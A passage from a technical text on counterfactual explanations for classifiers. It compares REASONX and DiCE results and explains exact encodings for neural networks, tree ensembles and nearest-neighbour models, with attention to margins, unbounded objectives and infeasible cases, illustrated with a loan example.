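State and colleagues evaluated REASONX on five datasets from the credit domain, with 100 test cases per dataset and trees at most three levels deep. They used each tree as the classifier itself, as a global surrogate and as a local surrogate. For the surrogates, the original classifier was XGBoost, which combines many trees.

One result concerns the shape of the answers. A single point has dimension 0, a line segment has dimension 1, and so on. The largest dimensions they found were:

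| Dataset | Continuous features | L1 | L∞, classifier or global surrogate | L∞, local surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| South German Credit | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 8 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Australian Credit Approval | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Every L1 answer was a single point because the trees tested one feature at a time. Each leaf of such a tree is a box, and moving any feature beyond its nearest value in the box adds to the L1 distance, so two points in the same leaf can't tie for nearest. Ties within a leaf are possible in an oblique tree, whose tests combine features, and they occur in the original lender's tree when both features can change.

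Under L∞, if the largest change is in a continuous feature, that feature's value is fixed and the other continuous features are free to vary. Give Me Some Credit has ten continuous features, so nine are free. If the largest change is in a category or an ordered level, all the continuous features are free, which explains the 4 for Adult. The local surrogates never change a category or level, so their count of free features is always one less than the number of continuous features.

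A person reading a nine-dimensional answer would have to work out which feature matters. But the answer is useful for showing how much else could change while the explanation stays minimal.

In this evaluation, the mean L∞ distance for Default of Credit Card Clients is larger than the mean L1 distance in all three settings, for example 0.140 against 0.113 when the tree is the classifier. The largest of several changes can't be more than their sum, so the two averages can't both be right for the same set of leaves.

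State and colleagues also compared REASONX with DiCE, a widely used tool that generates candidate inputs and tries them on the classifier. The test used 100 people from the Adult dataset and an XGBoost classifier. DiCE produced between two and five contrastive instances per person, with its usual preference for varied answers turned off. For each person, they recorded the L1 distance to the nearest one:

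| Method | Mean L1 distance to the nearest instance |
|---|---|
| DiCE, 2 instances | 1.036 |
| DiCE, 3 instances | 0.896 |
| DiCE, 4 instances | 0.855 |
| DiCE, 5 instances | 0.821 |
| REASONX, depth 3 | 0.065 |
| REASONX, depth 4 | 0.047 |
| REASONX, depth 5 | 0.047 |

The 0.065 figure covers only each person's nearest leaf. For a surrogate of the same depth, the distance averaged over the optima of all leaves was 0.361, so the user's choice of leaf matters a good deal.

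DiCE's instances look 13 to 16 times as far away as those from the depth-3 tree, but the comparison isn't like for like, because DiCE searched for changes that flip XGBoost's decision, whereas REASONX measured the distance to the boundary of a surrogate tree that agreed with XGBoost on 92.1 per cent of cases. Some of REASONX's nearest instances may not flip XGBoost's decision, and the comparison doesn't include a count of those that do. REASONX also had answers for only 96 per cent of the people, against 100 per cent for DiCE.

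Even so, one result counts against DiCE regardless of the surrogate. When State and colleagues made race and sex immutable, DiCE's mean distance with five instances fell from 0.821 to 0.532. Ruling out some changes can't reduce the true minimum distance, so if both runs used the same 100 people, DiCE's unrestricted answers were on average at least 0.289 farther away than the minimum.

*Counterfactual Maps* tests DiCE more fairly, by comparing its answers with the exact minimum for the same classifier. On random forests of 100 trees, trained on five datasets, the average distance of DiCE's valid answers ranged from 1.0 to 4.8 times the minimum. DiCE also failed to find a valid answer for up to 16.6 per cent of queries. It often misses the minimum by a wide margin, then, but all of these averages are well below the 13-fold gap in the comparison with a surrogate.

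## Neural networks, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour classifiers

Solving one linear program for each leaf works because a tree divides the inputs into flat-sided regions and makes a single decision in each. Many neural networks and tree ensembles also divide the inputs into flat-sided regions, but usually into far too many to search one at a time. Exact methods for these classifiers describe all the regions at once with 0/1 variables and rely on a solver to rule out most of the regions.

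### One binary variable for each unit

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant to get a number z. A common type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs z if z is positive, in which case the unit is on, and 0 otherwise, in which case it is off. Once we know which units are on, the network is linear. But 20 units have about a million on-off patterns, and each pattern would need its own linear program.

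The slack variables for the L1 distance needed no upper limit, because minimising the distance pushed them down. Nothing pushes down the output h of a ReLU unit, and if a high output helps to flip the decision, a solver will make h as large as it can. We can limit it with a 0/1 variable δ, provided that we know a lower bound l and an upper bound u for z, with l below 0 and u above it:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
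h ≤ u·δ
h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal z. If δ = 0, the first and third force h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. Mohammadi and colleagues took this encoding from research on verifying neural networks. *CONFEX* notes that the encoding can leave out a final layer that turns scores into probabilities, because that layer doesn't change which score is highest.

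Suppose a lender's network takes income x1 and savings x2, both in units of £10,000, and has one unit, h = max(0, x2 − 3), which is zero until savings exceed £30,000. The lender accepts when x1 + 4h ≥ 4. An applicant at (2, 2) scores 2. If h stays at zero, she needs £20,000 more income to be accepted. If she instead saves £15,000 more, h rises to 0.5 and her score to 4, so the nearest contrastive instance under L1 is (2, 3.5), at distance 1.5.

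If savings can be anything from 0 to £100,000, z lies between −3 and 7. A solver begins with the continuous relaxation, in which δ can be a fraction. At the applicant's present savings and δ = 0.2, the relaxed constraints let h rise to 1.4, although the real unit outputs 0. Her relaxed score is then 7.6, so the relaxation accepts her without any change and gives a useless lower bound of zero on the distance. Narrower bounds reduce the error:

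| Savings allowed | Bounds on z | Largest relaxed output at savings of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | −3 to 7 | 1.4 |
| 0 to 4 | −3 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 0 |

The last row covers every application within an L1 distance of 1. The unit is always off there, so it needs no binary variable. Income can't exceed 3 within that distance, which means the score can't reach 4 and no accepted application is that close. In a larger network, each unit whose state we can determine this way halves the number of patterns left to consider.

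For deeper layers, we compute the bounds from those of the previous layer. The quick way is interval arithmetic, which takes the worst case for each unit separately. Mohammadi and colleagues show how loose the resulting bounds can be with an example that leaves out the ReLUs. Two inputs lie between −1 and 2. One unit outputs their sum, another outputs minus their sum, and the network adds the two, so the result is always 0. Interval arithmetic puts the first unit between −2 and 4, the second between −4 and 2, and the result between −6 and 6, because it treats the two units as independent even though they can't both be high at once. Mohammadi and colleagues instead solve two linear programs for each hidden unit, one for its highest value and one for its lowest, with the earlier ReLUs relaxed.

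### Searching outwards from the query instance

Bounds are tightest when the search covers only inputs close to the query instance, so the 2020 algorithm starts there and works outwards. It first checks a very small interval of distances for a contrastive instance. If there is none, the next interval starts where the last one ended, and its upper end is twice as far out. Once an interval contains a contrastive instance, the algorithm halves it repeatedly to locate the minimum. It recalculates the bounds for every interval. For the one-unit network, it might check distances from 0 to 0.5, then 0.5 to 1, then 1 to 2, and then narrow the last interval to find the minimum at 1.5. A second version skips the intervals and has the solver minimise the distance directly.

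Mohammadi and colleagues tested both on networks with two layers of 10 units, using 500 cases from each of three datasets. Networks of about that size had been the limit for Karimi's logic-based method, whose solver might never finish on 20 units. The mixed-integer version that directly minimises the distance was faster than DiCE, their gradient-based baseline, and found closer instances. DiCE also found no such instance for 2 of the 500 people in the Adult income data.

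With larger networks, the solving time grew faster than DiCE's on the bigger datasets. The solver also began to make numerical errors, so a method that should always find an answer sometimes didn't. Across increasingly deep networks trained on a dataset on reoffending, the interval search returned valid answers in 93.7 per cent of cases on average, the direct version in 99.1 per cent and DiCE in 96.4 per cent.

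Pal and colleagues' tests of one of these formulations showed that depth is still the main obstacle. The exact baseline in *CONFEX* runs on networks with 50 hidden units, and according to the paper, the approach will probably struggle with very large models.

### Why one leaf at a time fails for an ensemble

A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees. In a random forest with hard voting, each tree casts one vote and the majority wins. With soft voting, the forest adds up the trees' confidence scores.

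Suppose a lender uses three trees with hard voting:

- Tree A accepts if income is at least £30,000.
- Tree B accepts if savings are at least £35,000.
- Tree C accepts if income and savings are both at least £25,000.

All three trees reject the applicant at (2, 2). The nearest inputs they accept are (3, 2) for A, (2, 3.5) for B and (2.5, 2.5) for C, but each of these gets only one of the three votes. The nearest input that the forest accepts is (3, 2.5), which gets the votes of A and C and is at an L1 distance of 1.5. This input isn't the nearest point in any one tree's accepting leaf.

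Artelt and Hammer describe a heuristic that takes each tree in turn, changes the input to flip that tree's decision, and keeps the closest result that also flips the ensemble. They note that it may find nothing, because a change that flips one tree to the desired class can flip others away from it. Another heuristic starts from an input that flips one tree and then searches nearby for inputs that flip more of them.

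To be sure of finding the smallest change, we have to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree. The trees above have 2, 2 and 3 leaves, so there are 12 combinations, 8 of which contain any inputs. A forest of 100 trees with 32 leaves each has 32¹⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 151 digits. Most are empty, but *Counterfactual Maps* notes that the number of non-empty regions can still grow exponentially.

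A mixed-integer program avoids listing every combination of leaves in a tree ensemble. It gives each leaf a 0/1 variable and requires exactly one leaf per tree to equal 1. Choosing a leaf requires the input to satisfy the tests on the path to it, and each class's score is a weighted sum of the leaf variables. The constraints and scores are linear, so a solver can discard large groups of combinations by branch and bound.

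Khouna and colleagues use constraint programming instead, which works with lists of possible values and removes those that can't be part of a solution. Their method rests on the fact that a forest can't distinguish between two incomes that fall between the same pair of thresholds. In the example, the income thresholds are 2.5 and 3 and the savings thresholds are 2.5 and 3.5, so each feature has only three intervals. The L1 cost of moving the applicant into each one is known in advance:

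| | Lowest interval | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Savings | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The solver picks one interval from each row and looks up the cost in a table, so it doesn't need exact incomes and the costs don't have to come from a linear distance.

A third approach translates the forest into true-or-false statements. A satisfiability (SAT) solver checks whether they can all be true at once. A MaxSAT solver also minimises the total weight of the optional statements that are false, and this weight represents the distance. Votes are easy to express in this form, but confidence scores require much larger encodings.

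Khouna and colleagues compared these methods on ten datasets with 5 to 57 features. Constraint programming did best overall. MaxSAT did well on moderately sized forests with hard voting, and mixed-integer programming was competitive for soft voting when the trees used a moderate number of thresholds per feature. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, gives the same ranking and attributes the success of exact methods to the combinatorial structure of ensembles.

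*Counterfactual Maps* brings back the leaf-by-leaf method by doing most of the computation in advance. It converts the whole forest into a compact set of boxes that gives exactly the same decisions, then indexes the boxes so that a search can skip those that are too far away. On datasets with 7 to 23 features and forests of 100 trees, each five levels deep, a query took between a few milliseconds and a fraction of a second and returned the exact minimum. The conversion is worthwhile only if many people need explanations from the same forest, since a new forest needs a new set of boxes.

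### Smoothing the trees

*FOCUS* gives up the guarantee so that it can use gradients. It replaces thresholds with smooth curves, so an income slightly too low for a test still passes it to some degree. For a threshold of 3, a gentle curve gives an income of 2 a value of 0.27 and an income of 2.5 a value of 0.38, a slope that the search can follow towards higher incomes. A curve ten times as steep is closer to the real test, but gives 0.00005 and 0.007, which leaves almost no slope to follow. The smoothed models agreed with the originals on at least 70 per cent of cases. The search accepts a change only if it flips the original ensemble's decision.

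Lucic and colleagues compared *FOCUS* with Feature Tweaking, which works on one tree at a time, in 36 combinations of dataset, model and distance measure. The average distance from the original input was significantly shorter for *FOCUS* in 20 combinations and longer in 8. *FOCUS* found a change that flipped the decision in every case, on forests of up to 500 trees.

The results for single trees also give a rough idea of how far *FOCUS* is from the minimum. Feature Tweaking's changes are valid there, so the smallest valid change can't be larger. Under L2 distance, the changes *FOCUS* found were on average 11, 12 and 19 per cent larger than Feature Tweaking's on three of the four datasets, and almost the same size on the fourth. The gap between *FOCUS* and the true minimum is at least that large.

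*CONFEX* allows a direct comparison with an exact solver, using networks of 50 hidden units and forests of only five trees. These are average L1 distances:

| Method | Housing, network | Housing, forest | German credit, network | German credit, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Wachter's loop | 0.08 | – | 0.40 | – |
| Feature Tweaking | – | 0.11 | – | 0.57 |
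| *FOCUS* | – | 0.09 | – | 0.55 |
| *CONFEX* | 0.21 | 0.18 | 2.58 | 2.58 |

On the housing data, Wachter's loop moved the input about four times as far as necessary. The figure for *FOCUS* is nine times the minimum, but the minimum is so small that rounding alone could put the true ratio anywhere from about 6 to 19.

In the German credit columns, some methods appear to find smaller changes on average than the minimum, which should be impossible. Part of the reason is that the averages leave out answers that failed to flip the decision, which were 16 per cent of the loop's answers and 48 per cent of Feature Tweaking's. These omissions can't fully explain the loop's result, because if every method explained the same cases, those left out would need an average minimum distance of about 8.5 to make up the difference. The columns also compare solutions to different problems. The exact solver had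 to return whole categories and valid levels, but some of its rivals did not, and moving part of the way to a new category is a shorter distance than moving all the way.

The distance in the *CONFEX* row is longer than the minimum by design, because the method looks for the nearest contrastive instance about which the classifier is confident. It uses conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of possible classes and uses held-out cases to calibrate the sets so that they contain the true class in, say, 90 per cent of cases. *CONFEX* requires the set for x' to contain only the target class. The 90 per cent rate applies to inputs that resemble the held-out cases. Contrastive instances often don't, so the method divides the inputs into small boxes and calibrates each one separately. In a simulated check on the housing networks, a single calibration for all inputs fell about 19 percentage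 points short of the 90 per cent target. The smallest boxes met the target, but with a distance about ten times the minimum.

### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores past cases and gives a new input the majority class of the k cases closest to it. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) worked out how hard it is to find the smallest change when k is odd and the same distance is used to pick the neighbours and measure the change.

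Under L2 distance with continuous features, the problem is solvable in polynomial time for any fixed k. To see why, take k = 1, one accepted case at (4, 4) and one refused case at (1, 1). An applicant gets the loan if she is at least as close to the first as to the second:

(x1 − 4)² + (x2 − 4)² ≤ (x1 − 1)² + (x2 − 1)²

Multiplying this out cancels the squares of x1 and x2 and leaves x1 + x2 ≥ 5, which is the original lender's rule. With more stored cases, an application is accepted if some accepted case is at least as close to it as every refused case. Each accepted case therefore has a region with one linear constraint for each refused case, and a quadratic program finds the point in that region nearest to the application being explained.

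For larger k, we need to search a region for each choice of neighbours. With 500 accepted and 500 refused cases, there are 500 regions when k = 1 and about 2.6 trillion when k = 5. Barceló and colleagues show that the exponent in the running time probably has to grow with k, and that the problem is NP-complete if k isn't fixed in advance.

Under L1, it is NP-complete even for k = 1 with a single stored case in each class. The absolute values don't cancel, and the effect of a change becomes almost all or nothing. Let the accepted case be (2, 3, 4), the refused case (1.7, 2.6, 3.5) and the query instance (0, 0, 0), which is 1.2 closer to the refused case. Raising the first feature from 0 to 1.7 brings the input closer to both cases by the same amount, so it achieves nothing. Only the last step, from 1.7 to 2, helps, and it makes up 0.6 of the difference. The three features work like items in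 a shop:

| Feature | Price of the full change | Difference made up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.0 |

She has to make up 1.2 to flip the decision. With a budget of 5, she can gain 1.4 from the first two, but with a budget of 4 she can gain at most 1.0. Finding the most valuable set of items that fits a limit is called the knapsack problem. Barceló and colleagues prove their result by turning any instance of one version of this problem into a classifier like this one.

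The difficulty comes from using L1 to pick the neighbours. If the classifier used L2 and L1 only measured the size of the change, each region would still have flat sides, and a linear program could find the smallest change that reaches it. When all features are 0 or 1 and the distance counts how many differ, the problem is again NP-complete for every odd k. For k = 1, solvers still found explanations in less than two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of cases.

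### Which models are easy

Here is the general picture for the main types of classifier:

| Classifier | Finding the smallest change |
|---|---|
| Linear, continuous features | Polynomial |
| Linear, 0/1 features with different costs | NP-hard |
| Single decision tree, one feature per test | Polynomial |
| Tree ensemble | NP-hard |
| ReLU network | NP-hard |
| Nearest neighbours, L2, fixed k | Polynomial |
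| Nearest neighbours, L2, any k | NP-hard |
| Nearest neighbours, L1 or 0/1 features | NP-hard, even for k = 1 |

In each polynomial case, the inputs in the target class form a manageable number of regions that are easy to search. The second row is another knapsack problem, because switching each feature adds some amount to the size of the change and some points to the score. If every switch adds the same amount to the size of the change, the problem becomes easy again, since we can start with the switches that add the most points.

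The hardness result that Artelt and Hammer cite for ensembles can be explained with a standard NP-hard problem. Given a list of conditions on yes-or-no features, each requiring at least one of three features to have a specified value, the problem is to decide whether any input satisfies the whole list. A small tree can check each condition. If a forest decides by majority vote and has 50 such trees plus 49 that always vote to reject, it accepts an input only when all 50 conditions hold. Finding any accepted input, at any distance, would therefore solve the original problem. For a lender's forest, finding an accepted input is rarely this hard, because the lender's past data usually contain plenty of accepted applicants. The hard part is proving that no other accepted input is closer than the one found.

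The result for ReLU networks comes from research on verification. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that verifying properties of these networks is NP-complete, and searching for a contrastive instance within a given distance is a problem of the same form.

### Text and images

Barceló and colleagues give an example in which changing 13 of 784 black-or-white pixels makes a nearest-neighbour classifier label a handwritten 4 as a 9. Exact solvers can still handle images this small. For longer texts and photographs, methods usually search over edits, such as replacing words, or over the internal representation of a model that generates realistic images. A small change in that representation may not be a small change in the picture. Proofs that no smaller change would work are also rare.

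## Problems with solutions but no minimum

A problem can have many contrastive instances but no closest one, because their distances may approach a limit that none of them reaches. The methods so far assume that a closest one exists. If the objective includes anything other than a distance, it may also have no lower bound.

### A limit that no input reaches

The original lender accepts an application when income plus savings is at least 5, in units of £10,000. Suppose it now requires a sum strictly above 5. Savings of 3 no longer get the applicant at (2, 2) her loan. Savings of 3.1 do, at an L1 distance of 1.1, and so do savings of 3.01, at a distance of 1.01. For any accepted application, the lender also accepts the one halfway between it and (2, 3), which is closer to (2, 2). The distances get as close to 1 as we like but never equal it, so they have an infimum, or greatest lower bound,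 of 1 and no minimum.

The original rule has the same problem in the opposite direction. It accepts an applicant at (3, 3), who may ask what smallest change would have led to a refusal. Her sum would have to fall below 5, so the distances to refused applications also approach 1 without reaching it. An input on the boundary belongs to only one of the two classes, so usually a smallest change exists in only one direction.

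Some searches work even when there is no minimum. Karimi and colleagues' method only checks whether a contrastive instance exists within a given distance. For the strict lender, none exists within a distance of 1 but one exists within 1.001, so the method can still narrow down the limit as precisely as we like. If we measure distance by counting the changed features, there is always a minimum, because any nonempty set of counts has a smallest member. A linear program, however, can't contain a strict inequality, so we have to replace it.

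### Including the boundary or keeping a margin

The simplest replacement counts the boundary as part of the target class. Russell does this by requiring a score of 0 or less. Artelt and Hammer write the condition as a strict inequality but call the result a linear or quadratic program, which standard solvers accept only with ≤. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound for a linear classifier whose weight vector has length 1. The bound uses |w·x| as the distance from an input to its closest contrastive instance, which under L2 is the distance to the boundary. The paper's classifier returns the sign of w·x, which is 0 on the boundary and so matches neither class.

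Including the boundary gives the strict lender's problem a minimum of 1, which is the correct limit. But the lender refuses every application at that distance, so the answer doesn't flip the decision. It is still useful if we present it as a limit, by telling the applicant that she needs more than £10,000 in extra savings.

The other replacement adds a small margin ε, so the constraint becomes x1 + x2 ≥ 5 + ε. With ε = 0.01, the minimum distance is 1.01, and the applicant learns that another £10,100 would get her the loan. This is true, but it isn't quite the smallest change, since £10,050 would also be enough.

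REASONX's relax operator adds a margin of this kind. The name is misleading because a relaxation in optimisation normally enlarges the allowed region. This operator shrinks it, so any error in the resulting minimum is an overestimate. State and colleagues describe the operator in one place as including boundary points and in another, correctly, as "a closed inner approximation".

Shrinking the region can remove every solution. If the applicant can save at most another £10,050, she could reach savings of 3.005, which the strict lender would accept, but a margin of 0.01 makes the problem infeasible. A decision-tree leaf narrower than ε disappears in the same way.

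The margin is visible in REASONX's answers. For the 61-year-old man in the Adult data, the tree's threshold is a capital gain of $5,095.50, and REASONX's answer is $5,095.51. The extra cent is ε, which State and colleagues set to 0.01. The cent isn't needed in the opposite direction, because the tree tests whether the gain is at most the threshold, and a gain equal to the threshold falls on the lower-income side. For a 41-year-old man whom a similar tree classified as earning above $50,000, the nearest contrastive instance has a gain of exactly $5,119, that tree's threshold.

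A query that doesn't minimise anything can keep its strict inequalities. For the 61-year-old, REASONX then returns two regions, one with gains above $5,095.50 and up to $5,316.50, and another with gains above $7,055.50. This tells him more than the single figure of $5,095.51, from which he might conclude that any larger gain would work, even though a gain of $6,000 is in neither region.

### Query instances with missing values

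A strict inequality can also come from the query instance. REASONX lets a user leave some of the instance's features unspecified, for example to ask about everyone with an income of £20,000 whom the original lender refused. The query then fixes x1 = 2 and leaves x2 open, except that x2 < 3 because the lender refused these people. If their income can't change, the contrastive instance must have x'1 = 2 and x'2 ≥ 3. Without minimising, this is the whole answer, the same as for the applicant whose savings we knew.

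If we minimise the distance x'2 − x2, the query fails, although every savings balance of £30,000 or more would be a valid answer. The accepted savings must be at least 3 and the refused savings can be anything below 3, so the distance is always positive but its infimum is 0. REASONX's inf operator then requires x'2 = x2, which is impossible.

With the margin, the first condition becomes x2 ≤ 3 − ε. The smallest distance is then ε, between refused savings of x2 = 3 − ε and accepted savings of x'2 = 3. (The paper prints these two values the wrong way round, which would leave the accepted person with too little in savings and the refused one with enough.)

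This answer is correct, but it describes only the people who just missed getting a loan. Someone with savings of £10,000 needs another £20,000. When the query instance is incomplete, minimising also sets the missing values to those that make the change smallest. To find out what would be enough for everyone in the group, it is better to keep the answer x'2 ≥ 3 without minimising.

Adding a known constraint can make the margin unnecessary. If nobody in the group has more than £25,000 in savings, then x2 ≤ 2.5, and the smallest distance is 0.5, from 2.5 to 3.

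Leaving a value open does little harm when the feature isn't part of the change. In one of State and colleagues' examples, the person is 19 or younger and must stay the same age. The answer is a capital gain of $5,119.01, whatever that age is. In their synthetic example, the first feature of the query instance is 1100 and the second can take any value in a range. Two leaves contain contrastive instances. In one, the nearest instances form a line, with a point for each possible value of the second feature. The other has a single nearest instance, because only the lowest value in the range gives the shortest distance.

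### How large the margin should be

A suitable ε depends on the units. A margin of 0.01 is one cent of capital gain, 36 seconds of a working week measured in hours, or nearly four days of age. In the loan example it is £100. If a test uses a weighted sum of several features, ε is in units of the score, and by the dual-norm formula it adds ε/‖w‖\* to the distance. Doubling all the weights and the threshold halves this addition without changing any decision.

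A very small ε may have no effect. REASONX's default is machine epsilon, which is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the usual double-precision format. This is the gap between 1 and the next number the format can represent, and the gaps are wider between larger numbers. Around 5,095.5 they are about 9 × 10⁻¹³, so adding machine epsilon to 5,095.5 just gives 5,095.5. The same happens at any threshold of 4 or more.

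Solvers also make small errors. They usually treat a constraint as satisfied if the violation is below a tolerance, often about one millionth, so a margin smaller than the tolerance gives no protection. In the synthetic example with the missing value, REASONX returned 1003.99999 for a feature that should have been 1004, which State and colleagues attribute to numerical rounding. The error was harmless because the target leaf included values just below 1004. At a strict threshold, an error of the same size in the wrong direction would put the answer in the original class unless the margin were larger than the error.

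The margin therefore needs to be well above the solver's tolerance but below the smallest change that matters. This is easy for whole-number features. If a person must have more than two bank accounts, she needs at least three, and any ε up to 1 gives that answer. Choosing 0.5 leaves room for rounding errors and excludes no solutions. Similarly, if capital gains are in whole cents, the smallest gain above $5,095.50 is $5,095.51, so a margin of one cent excludes no solutions.

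State and colleagues justify the margin partly by the uncertainty about where a tree should split the data. A one-cent margin does little about this uncertainty, since the two trees they trained on different halves of the data had thresholds $23.50 apart. Such a margin ensures that a minimum exists, but it doesn't protect the person against a new version of the classifier.

### Objectives with no lower limit

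A distance is never negative, so minimising one can't be an unbounded problem, even if the target class extends forever. The original lender sets no upper limit on income or savings, yet the minimum distance from (2, 2) is 1. The accepted application (3, 2) is at distance 1, so we can ignore everything farther away. The accepted applications that remain form a bounded region that includes its boundary, and a norm always has a minimum on such a region. The same argument works for any classifier with numerical features, as long as the allowed part of the target class isn't empty and includes its boundary.

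(An endless region does cause trouble when REASONX checks a surrogate tree's rule against the original classifier, because the tool can't sample evenly from a region without limits. State and colleagues had to add limits such as 1 to 99 working hours a week before they could check one of their rules this way.)

An objective can lose its lower limit if it adds up signed differences in place of absolute ones. Take the lender who accepts when 2·x1 + x2 ≥ 7, and suppose we minimise

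(x'1 − 2) + (x'2 − 2)

The applicant can start from the accepted point (2, 3) and trade savings for income. Each extra unit of income makes up for two units of savings, so (2 + t, 3 − 2t) is on the boundary for every t. The objective at that point is 1 − t, which falls without limit as t grows. At t = 100, she has £1 million more in income and owes £1.97 million, and the change as measured by the objective is −99.

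Ruling out debt gives the problem a minimum, but at the wrong point, (3.5, 0). The objective there is −0.5 because savings fall by more than income rises. The L1 distance to this point is 3.5, while the smallest L1 distance to any solution is 0.5. Signed differences are safe for 0/1 variables, where Russell uses them, because each variable can move in only one direction and by at most 1.

Subtracting a distance causes a different problem. The slack variables for L1 distance have no upper limit, so if t is one of them and the objective contains −t, minimising pushes t up and nothing stops it. The objective then falls without limit even if every feature has a fixed value, so limits on the features aren't enough. The slack variable needs an upper limit too, which we can provide with a 0/1 variable b. If u is the signed difference, we add

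t ≤ u + M·b
t ≤ −u + M·(1 − b)

where M is at least twice the largest possible size of u. With b = 0, the first constraint stops t from exceeding u. With b = 1, the second stops it from exceeding −u. Together with the original constraints, they make t equal to |u|. We need limits on the features to know how large M must be, and the new 0/1 variables turn a linear program into a mixed-integer one.

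### The cost of asking for variety

People subtract distances when they want several explanations that differ from one another. For a set of contrastive instances, State and colleagues minimise

λ · (mean distance from x) − (mean pairwise distance)

The first term favours instances close to the query instance, and the second favours instances far from each other. The mean in the second term includes each instance's zero distance from itself, so for two instances it is half the distance between them.

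For the applicant at (2, 2) and the original lender, consider the two instances (2.5 + r, 2.5 − r) and (2.5 − r, 2.5 + r). Both are on the boundary, and raising r moves them apart. The L1 distance between them is 4r, so the mean pairwise distance is 2r. Each is at distance 1 from the applicant until r reaches 0.5, and at distance 2r after that. For r ≥ 0.5, the objective is therefore 2rλ − 2r, or 2r(λ − 1):

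| r | Mean distance from x | Mean pairwise distance | Objective, λ = 0.5 | Objective, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | −5 | 10 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | −50 | 100 |

With λ = 0.5, the objective keeps falling as the instances move apart, so there is no minimum. Some of these instances have negative income or savings, but there is still no minimum if negative amounts are forbidden. The instances (2 + R, 2) and (2, 2 + R) give an objective of R(λ − 1) for any R of at least 1, which falls without limit as R grows when λ is below 1.

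With λ = 2, the best pair is (3, 2) and (2, 3), the two ends of the segment of nearest instances. Two instances can't be farther from each other than the sum of their distances from the applicant, so the mean pairwise distance is never more than the mean distance from her. Since the mean distance from her is at least 1, the objective can't fall below λ − 1 for any λ of 1 or more, and this pair reaches that value.

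Larger sets need a larger λ. Applying the same argument to each pair in a set of n instances shows that the objective can't become negative if λ is at least 2(n − 1)/n. This threshold is 1 for two instances and 4/3 for three, and it is always below 2. State and colleagues selected three instances with λ = 0.5.

Limits on the features ensure that a minimum exists but may put it at those limits. If income and savings can each range from 0 to 10, the best pair at λ = 0.5 is (10, 0) and (0, 10), with an objective of −5. The applicant would learn that she could get the loan with an income of £100,000 and no savings, or with £100,000 in savings and no income. If the upper limits were 20, the recommended amounts would double, although the lender's rule would be the same.

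State and colleagues avoid the missing minimum by choosing the three instances from an existing pool. A finite pool has finitely many sets of three (364 for a pool of 14, for example), so one of them must have the lowest value. In this experiment, they used trees up to five levels deep to get more candidates.

Using a pool doesn't change the objective, though, so distant explanations can still score better than near ones. If the pool contained (3, 2), (2, 3), (12, 2) and (2, 12), the best pair at λ = 0.5 would be the last two, whose objective is −5, compared with −0.5 for the first two. It helps if the pool contains only the nearest instance in each leaf, because then no explanation involves a larger change than is needed to reach its leaf.

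They ran the selection for 50 people from the Adult data and compared it with choosing the three closest instances. The objective values clustered tightly around zero when they chose by closeness alone and were much more spread out when they included diversity. A statistical test confirmed that the two distributions differ. Changing the selection rule would be expected to produce this difference, which isn't evidence that people would find the more varied sets more useful.

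Russell gets several explanations by forbidding the changes used in earlier ones. The objective is still an ordinary distance, so the problem can't be unbounded. But he doesn't measure how different the explanations are, and later ones can differ from earlier ones only in details that hardly affect the decision.

### Whole numbers without limits

Whole-number features also need limits because branch and bound may otherwise never finish. Suppose a leaf of an oblique tree accepts people whose number of bank accounts, a, exceeds their number of credit cards, c, by between 0.25 and 0.75. No whole numbers satisfy this, but a solver that starts with the continuous relaxation finds solutions such as a = 2.25 and c = 2.

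The solver then splits the problem into a ≤ 2 and a ≥ 3. In the second branch, c must be at least 2.25, so the solver rounds this up and tries c ≥ 3. Now a must be at least 3.25, so it tries a ≥ 4, and so on. Each split rules out the current fractional solution but leaves another slightly farther away. The search ends at zero in the first branch, where the numbers go down, but goes on forever in the second unless a or c has an upper limit. With a limit of 50 on each, it would end after about a hundred splits.

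Minimising a distance helps if a contrastive instance exists elsewhere. Once the solver finds one at distance 10, for example, it can discard every branch whose lower bound is above 10, which leaves only finitely many combinations of whole numbers. But a solver that follows one branch to its end before trying another may never find that first instance.

REASONX avoids this by giving every whole-number feature a lowest and a highest value. Russell's only whole-number variables are indicators that must be 0 or 1. For a count such as the number of bank accounts, the highest value in the data is a natural limit, but a limit that is too low can exclude the nearest contrastive instance. A user can rule this out by checking that every whole-number value outside the limits would require a larger change than the answer does.

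## When no permitted change flips the decision

Limits on the features stop a search from running forever, but they can also make the problem infeasible by ruling out every contrastive instance. If the income of the applicant at (2, 2) can't change, she needs savings of 3 to get a loan from the original lender. If she can save at most another £5,000, no permitted change will get her the loan.

Her problem comes from an immutable feature combined with a bound on another feature, but an immutable feature can prevent a flip by itself. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) cites a British model for allocating donor livers that left young patients with no chance of a transplant, however ill they were.

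The classifier can also be the cause. A small decision tree may have no leaf for a rare class, so no input gets that decision. A lender may also require a higher probability of repayment than an applicant can reach. Suppose the classifier estimates this probability as 1 / (1 + e^−(x1 + x2 − 5)), and an applicant can raise x1 + x2 to 5.5 at most. Her probability then reaches 0.62, which is enough for a lender who requires 0.5, but a lender who requires 0.8 would need a sum of about 6.39.

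A search can also fail because it runs on a surrogate model instead of the real classifier. If every input in the surrogate's training data got the same decision, the surrogate has no decision boundary, so the search finds nothing even if a small change would flip the real classifier's decision.
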